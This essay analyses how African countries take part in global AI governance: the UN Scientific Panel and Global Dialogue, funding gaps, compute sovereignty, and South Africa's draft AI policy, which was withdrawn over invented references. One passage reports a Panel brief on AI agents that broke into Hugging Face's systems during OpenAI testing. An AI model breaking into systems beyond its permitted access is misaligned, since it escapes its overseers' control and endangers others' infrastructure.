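**A scientific panel** of 30 to 50 experts would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, risks and uncertainties, and shorter digests on uses of AI in areas such as health and farming. Governments and individuals could nominate members, and the membership would have to be diverse by region and gender. Members would volunteer their time, which is easier for a professor with a light teaching load than for one at an overcrowded university.

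**A policy dialogue** would bring governments together twice a year, with companies and civil society, to compare rules, discuss the panel's findings and voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents. It would take place alongside existing UN meetings in New York, Geneva and the Global South to help small delegations that cannot afford another trip.

The network and the fund would share the benefits of AI. The proposals for them go further than the UNESCO clauses on benefit-sharing because they describe who would provide what, and roughly at what cost. The panel and the dialogue would share influence over decisions, but only indirectly, by affecting what governments believe about AI and what they discuss. Neither could stop a company from doing anything. The data framework would share some benefits and some influence, since countries would help write the terms and might then earn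 something from them.

A fund can also leave its recipients with little say. The UN Advisory Body wanted an inclusive board for the fund, made up of governments, companies, philanthropists, civil society and UN agencies, but it did not specify how many seats recipient countries would have. If donors held most of the seats, Africans would get computing time for projects that others had chosen.

### What Ruttkamp-Bloem means by capacity

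In 2023 Ruttkamp-Bloem combined three concepts into an idea of capacity that covers more than machines. AI readiness, which UNESCO's assessments measure, is the set of conditions a country starts from. National AI capital, a concept she took from another scholar, is a country's ability to develop and apply AI and to cope with the problems it causes. Her own addition, AI ethics capital, is the knowledge, skills and competence of the people who build, regulate or use AI. It shapes their habits, which in turn shape the country's guidelines.

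All three change over time and differ between countries. She concludes that rules should be scalable, so that a country with few trained regulators can begin modestly and do more later. This is sensible, but she gives no way to measure AI ethics capital, so it is hard to tell when a country has enough to do more.

Her argument also implies that digital literacy has to come before ethics, because people who have never used the internet can hardly judge whether an AI system treats them fairly or help to write the rules for it. She warned against assuming that young Africans understand AI because they are young. Her favourite example of a remedy is Rwanda's digital ambassadors programme, in which the government pays graduate students and young entrepreneurs to teach digital skills in rural areas. They teach in local languages and concentrate on services people there can use. She calls the programme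 a success, though she offers no figures on what the participants learned.

African governments were asking for this sort of help before the UN Advisory Body existed. In a 2021 UNESCO survey, 32 African countries requested support with building human and institutional capacity, 27 with partnerships and 26 with policy advice. Ruttkamp-Bloem took this as evidence that Africans recognise the need. The survey is weaker evidence of their priorities, because UNESCO was asking about help in its own fields, which do not include building infrastructure such as power stations.

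She is less enthusiastic about putting AI straight into schools. People often told her that generative AI would transform African education for the better. In the 2024 interview with TUM IEAI, she replied that children in rural areas might have no access to it, and that the quality of its answers was a known problem. She thought it would be "really, really, really dangerous" where children had no teacher to guide them.

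Models have improved a great deal since then, which weakens the worry about wrong answers but not the worry about access. Her point about teachers is harder to assess, because a child with no teacher is the least able to notice a mistake but also has the most to gain from a tutor that is usually right. Researchers could test this by comparing pupils who use the same app with and without an adult to help them.

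### Build or rent?

An African government that wants compute can build data centres at home or rent time from cloud companies, whose machines are mostly in the Global North. The UN Advisory Body did not settle which to choose. The network it proposed would share existing machines, and the body's members warned that "the answer may not always be more compute".

The blog post from the Center for Global Development urges caution about building data centres in Africa. They need a great deal of capital and a constant power supply, which in its view most of the continent is years from providing. The post doesn't rule out building them, but recommends that governments fund cheaper things first. In 2023, 63 per cent of Africans owned a mobile phone and only 37 per cent used the internet, so a chatbot that works by text message could reach many more people. The obstacle is the price of the messages.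 A hundred exchanges cost about $0.09 in computing and $5.32 in text messages, mostly because of the operators' markup, which regulators could reduce. Chatbots that work over ordinary phone calls would also reach the third of African adults who cannot read or write well, but in 2025 speech recognition still got 30 to 50 per cent of words wrong in languages such as Swahili.

Events in 2026 have supported the worry about electricity. Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) uses the suspension of a flagship Kenyan project to illustrate the gap between data centre plans and what the grid can supply.

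The reply is about digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own data and computing. Blade Nzimande, a South African minister, and Eliud Owalo of Kenya have warned that relying on foreign clouds deepens dependence on foreign technology. The same blog post concedes that the danger is real, citing Elon Musk's public musing about cutting off the Ukrainian army's access to his Starlink satellite network. A government whose hospital records are stored on a foreign company's servers has similar reasons to worry. *Bridging the new digital divide*, from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, adds the practical point that Africa depends on a handful of undersea cables, which makes distant services slow and easy to disrupt.

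Owning chips can also be cheaper than renting them. The UN Advisory Body knew of a company in the Global South that spent $70 million renting chips for three months to train one language model. The Body thought that owning them would have cost many times less. That saving is likely only if the owner uses the chips heavily, because they go out of date quickly. The World Economic Forum says many African data centres already have partly empty equipment racks, and blames uncertain demand and the price of GPUs. In some African markets, one high-end GPU costs about as much as an average person earns in a year.

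The sovereignty argument is a sound case for local control, but building data centres locally does not guarantee that control. Mzekandaba notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have built data centres in South Africa. These reduce delays and may help to keep records under South African law, but the companies still decide who can use the machines. Even a government-owned data centre would run on imported chips.

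It probably makes sense for most African countries to own, or share with neighbours, enough computing capacity for data they must not lose, such as health and tax records, and to rent the rest. How much they should own or share will depend on the country. South Africa already has 55 data centres, while a country that cannot reliably power its hospitals would do better to spend the money on electricity.

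## 2025 to 2026: New UN bodies and the limits of a seat at the table

Few African governments could pay for shared computing centres on their own, which is one reason the UN Advisory Body proposed a global fund. The UN General Assembly acted first on two cheaper proposals, agreeing on 26 August 2025, after six months of negotiations, to set up the scientific panel and the policy dialogue. The resolution did not create the fund, the capacity network or the data framework. Scott Timcke, who wrote many of Research ICT Africa's submissions to the UN, welcomed the panel and the dialogue in the institute's *UN establishes AI governance institutions*, but said that keeping economic justice "front and centre" in them would take hard work.

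### Who sits on the Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. More than 2,600 people from 140 countries applied. The members review existing research and write a yearly report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it.

The General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. These figures come from *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief by Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. By these figures, 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. According to Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, an essay by a former employee of the International Atomic Energy Agency, small island states and smaller African countries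 were especially likely to be absent. The essayist suspects quiet dissatisfaction, but small missions may have had nobody free to attend, and some countries may have lost their vote because they owed the UN money.

At least three members of the panel work at African public universities: Tegawendé Bissyandé in Burkina Faso, Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende in Uganda and Vukosi Marivate in South Africa. *AI for Development research partners appointed to the UN’s new expert panel*, published by the Canadian development agency IDRC, names them because all three run laboratories that IDRC funds jointly with the British government. Africa may have more than three members, but it would need 11 to match its share of UN membership.

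Marivate, a co-founder of Masakhane, is a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria, where Ruttkamp-Bloem teaches philosophy. He shares her objection to companies using African labour in places where workers have little protection. He does not expect the Panel's work to lead to a single global framework, but he considers a wider range of voices an achievement in itself.

That range looks narrower when second nationalities and employers are counted. Envoy's essayist calculates that more than two thirds of the members come from the Global North or hold a second nationality from there, which would leave at most 13 with only Southern nationality. The essay does not list them. The essayist also writes that most members work for Northern institutions or multinational technology companies. Some members are hard to classify, such as Bissyandé, who is also chief scientist at a research centre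 in Luxembourg.

Choosing members partly by region could in principle reduce the Panel's expertise. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and decline if they lose the balance between them. The UN had 65 applicants for each seat, so it could probably get both without giving up much of either.

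The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covers seven areas, including health, education, farming, culture and human rights as well as security. The Panel's members warn that by the time governments have clear evidence about a risk, it may be too late to act.

In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief on a single topic, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It concerns AI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, while OpenAI was testing them. The Panel's members warn that a local failure of this kind could spread across borders. A country with few security engineers would be badly placed to deal with it. The choice of topic fits Ruttkamp-Bloem's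 view that the whole world is at risk from AI, although a critic could complain that the Panel began with an accident between Northern technology companies and not with labellers' pay or African languages.

### What the Global Dialogue can do

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with Estonia and El Salvador as co-chairs. The co-chairs proposed four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, the gaps between countries, safety, and human rights. The Dialogue cannot make binding decisions, and its co-chairs write a summary of each meeting. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* argues that it still has some power, because governments can use it to set the agenda and agree on what they expect of one another.

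During the preparations, the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, raised their lack of infrastructure, connections and skills. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South and asked for benefit-sharing. It also warned that poorer countries could come to depend on foreign systems trained on their own national data. Ruttkamp-Bloem makes a similar complaint. A joint statement by civil society groups, published by the African digital rights organisation CIPESA (2026), was harsher. It said AI innovation had consolidated "the neocolonial structures of development" and criticised Chinese companies as well as American ones.

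The UN Advisory Body had wanted some meetings to be held in the Global South, but the first two Dialogues are in Geneva and New York. Narayanan and Danish point out that this brings back the problem of visas, and they want a Southern country to host the third. Their precedent is the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in its series held in the Global South, which more than half a million people attended in person. By March, 92 countries had signed the summit's declaration, a large number given how few Southern countries had joined the initiatives the Advisory Body examined. However, the declaration is mostly aspirational, so signing it committed countries to little.

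### The missing money

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, included the fund in a July 2025 report on voluntary ways to pay for capacity building. In New Delhi, he called for it to receive $3 billion. The South Centre brief still described the fund as a proposal in mid-May 2026.

Three billion dollars would cover three years at the top of the Advisory Body's range, or more than eight at the bottom, but it would not build many data centres. According to the brief, data centres cost at least $5 million to $6 million a megawatt to build in Asia and the Pacific, and building in Africa can cost 10 to 20 per cent more than the world average. At $6 million a megawatt, the whole fund would build 500 megawatts to be split among all poor regions, and the chips would cost extra. The fund could achieve more by paying for things that countries share, as the Advisory Body had in mind.

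African governments have had no more luck with a fund of their own. They planned one of $60 billion in their Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, but it had yet to take off in July 2026, according to Munga (2026), in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*

As for the capacity network, the General Assembly told the Global Dialogue to work on closing capacity gaps through existing mechanisms. The nearest equivalent in Africa may be the group of university laboratories that IDRC and the British government support, including those of the three Panel members. These laboratories work on local priorities but, like UNESCO's readiness assessments, depend on Northern donors. Governments have therefore acted on the proposals for sharing influence more widely before those for sharing computers and money.

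### Seats without expertise at home

Little public information is available about Ruttkamp-Bloem's own work in 2025 and 2026, including her work for COMEST and on the UNESCO Chair "AI for Community Resilience". In May 2026, the Academy of Science of South Africa (ASSAf) listed her as one of 14 members of the steering committee of its AI Forum, which advises on AI policy, ethics and academic integrity. She does not seem to have published an assessment of the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue, so her answers to critics of inclusion have to come from her earlier work.

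One of those critics, Envoy's essayist, saw many senior officials from poor countries at the IAEA. Many of those countries had too few specialists to make use of nuclear science, which covers cancer treatment, soil and water management and food safety as well as power stations, so the officials' presence was less of a triumph of inclusion than it looked. Their countries' most talented people often went to Northern universities, and weak laboratories and poor career prospects made it hard to return. Such a country has a national in a high position but no institution at home that can use the agency's knowledge. The essayist fears that the same will happen with the Scientific Panel, since most of its members made their careers in the North.

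This is a good objection to judging inclusion by counting seats, but it is less damaging to Ruttkamp-Bloem, whose idea of capacity already includes expertise at home. The Panel also did not recruit only emigrants, since three African members have laboratories in their home countries. And poor countries need seats to ask for capacity, as the Group of 77 did before the Dialogue. But these requests have not yet led to a fund, so the objection still largely holds.

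*Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025) reports a survey of people in African institutions. Respondents broadly agreed that Africa should help to lead global discussions of AI governance. Yet only 10 per cent were highly confident that AI policies in their own country or workplace were inclusive, and most said their institution had no guidelines on AI ethics.

### South Africa's withdrawn AI policy

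South Africa is a revealing test of capacity because it has more than most African countries do. It has data centres, an academy of science with a committee on AI, and researchers such as Ruttkamp-Bloem and Marivate.

The government published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 and gave the public two months to comment. Within about two weeks, the news site News24 reported that several of the academic journals in the draft's reference list did not exist. Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the credibility of the whole document, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

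Malatsi told a parliamentary committee in May that internal checks had missed the problem and acknowledged that nobody had disclosed using AI to compile the references. His department suspended two officials while it investigated. *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal*, by Dludla for Reuters, reported that he also appointed seven experts to review the text and replace the faulty citations. According to ITWeb, the committee was not satisfied with his explanation. By September Malatsi had made a simpler admission, which Whitehead (2026) used as the headline *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*.

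In June ASSAf called for independent experts to scrutinise policy that officials write with the help of AI, and for officials to disclose that help and document their sources. It also warned that AI systems may reproduce existing inequalities in whose knowledge counts, a concern familiar from Ruttkamp-Bloem's work on epistemic injustice. It therefore wants support for African languages, local data and scholarship from the Global South. The academy took this position under the guidance of a committee to which she belongs, but her own contribution is not clear from it.

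The revised policy is running late. In May, the department expected to send it to cabinet by November 2026 and open it to public comment in January 2027. By late October, the cabinet deadline had moved to March 2027, with public comment to follow (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). In late November, the officials in charge of the redraft told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it (Whitehead, 2026, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*). By then, members of Parliament were considering a separate AI act.

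The episode shows that a country can have experts and still fail to use them. Checking whether a journal exists takes minutes and requires no knowledge of AI. The ministry had no routine that made somebody check, and neither a data centre nor a seat on a UN panel would have supplied one. Ruttkamp-Bloem's broad idea of capacity fits the case better than a count of chips or doctorates.

The mistake does not show that South Africans cannot write a sound AI policy. Malatsi said much of the content had met no significant challenge, though the false references make it hard to know what it was based on. A chatbot can invent references for a ministry in any country, so the mistake is not specifically African.

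Publication also worked as a safeguard, because journalists found in two weeks what the government had missed. Whitehead (2026) reports in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* that the redraft will stay private until cabinet approves it for comment. Keeping it private is an odd lesson to draw from the affair, and it leaves South Africans with less say in their government's policy for now.

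### Whose interests a Southern seat represents

Even a well-prepared Southern delegation may not speak for the rest of the South. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, sort countries by what they can do and by what they want from AI governance. They arrive at four types:

- Most members of the African Union put development first.
- The South-East Asian countries in ASEAN balance the rules of different powers.
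- India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want control over their own technology and have some means to get it.
- Pacific and Caribbean island states mostly work through regional and international bodies and borrow their templates.

Cai and Guan conclude that the Global South is unlikely to become a third pole beside the big powers soon. They expect looser cooperation on particular issues, such as affordable compute, open models and data in local languages. They also think seats matter less than the ability to test models, regulate purchases, build data sets and get computing time. They describe China's AI diplomacy in flattering terms, but that does not affect their point about divisions within the South, where the United Arab Emirates can afford AI capability that Malawi cannot.

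Research ICT Africa replies with a plan for Africa alone. It wants African delegations to agree on a position beforehand and insist on the African Union's AI strategy as the common baseline. Otherwise each state will negotiate separately with the dominant powers, which can break up a common front by offering incentives to selected states. A common position seems feasible on Cai and Guan's own account, since they put most African Union members in the same group. But a government will still find it hard to refuse a data centre for the sake of continental unity. In *The Politics of Inevitability*, Schoemaker (2026) makes the related argument that competition between American, Chinese and UN models of governance narrows the choices of states with little capacity.

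Ruttkamp-Bloem's argument does not depend on Southern countries sharing a common interest. If exclusion is harmful because designers and regulators miss what people know, then differences among the excluded are a reason to include more of them. A teacher in Fiji and a nurse in Niger would notice different faults in the same system. But this reasoning also weakens regional counts as a measure of inclusion, because an Indian member adds little knowledge of Niger even if the UN has divided its seats fairly between North and South.

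### More commissions, and what they deliver

Each new body adds seats, but also more meetings for governments to follow. On 2 July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology, launched another body, the AI for Good Global Commission, with 40 members from governments, companies and international organisations. Munga, a former adviser to the Kenyan government, points out that the commission met in Geneva that month alongside the Scientific Panel, the Global Dialogue and an older UN forum on digital cooperation, all with similar agendas. A ministry with three people who understand AI can't follow all of them properly, while a large company can send a team to each.

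The new commission builds on the ITU's Broadband Commission, which made more than 70 policy recommendations over 15 years and helped start a project that connects schools to the internet. When the Broadband Commission closed in 2025, it had missed several of its targets, including getting everyone online. Africa remains furthest from that goal. The missed targets suggest that advocacy may not be enough, but they are weak evidence that the commission achieved nothing, because it did not control the money for cables and masts and nobody knows how many people would be online without it.

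Munga would keep the new commission. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda co-chairs it, and the digital ministers of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo are members, so Africans form the largest regional group of policymakers on it. She thinks they could use it to coordinate, bring in private investment and turn the Scientific Panel's findings into practical measures, which would give the commission a job the other bodies don't have.

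Narayanan and Danish, in the South Centre brief, accept that there are too many overlapping forums and propose to link them. They want the organisers to compare what the summits promised with what governments have carried out, and to pay for poorer countries to take part. The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) asked for commitments with financing and "measurable progress". Together, the brief and the statement concede most of Munga's objection and offer a way to act on it. The Global Digital Compact, agreed in 2024, called for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The UN plans to review it in the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027, and by then it should be easy to check whether the fund has any money.
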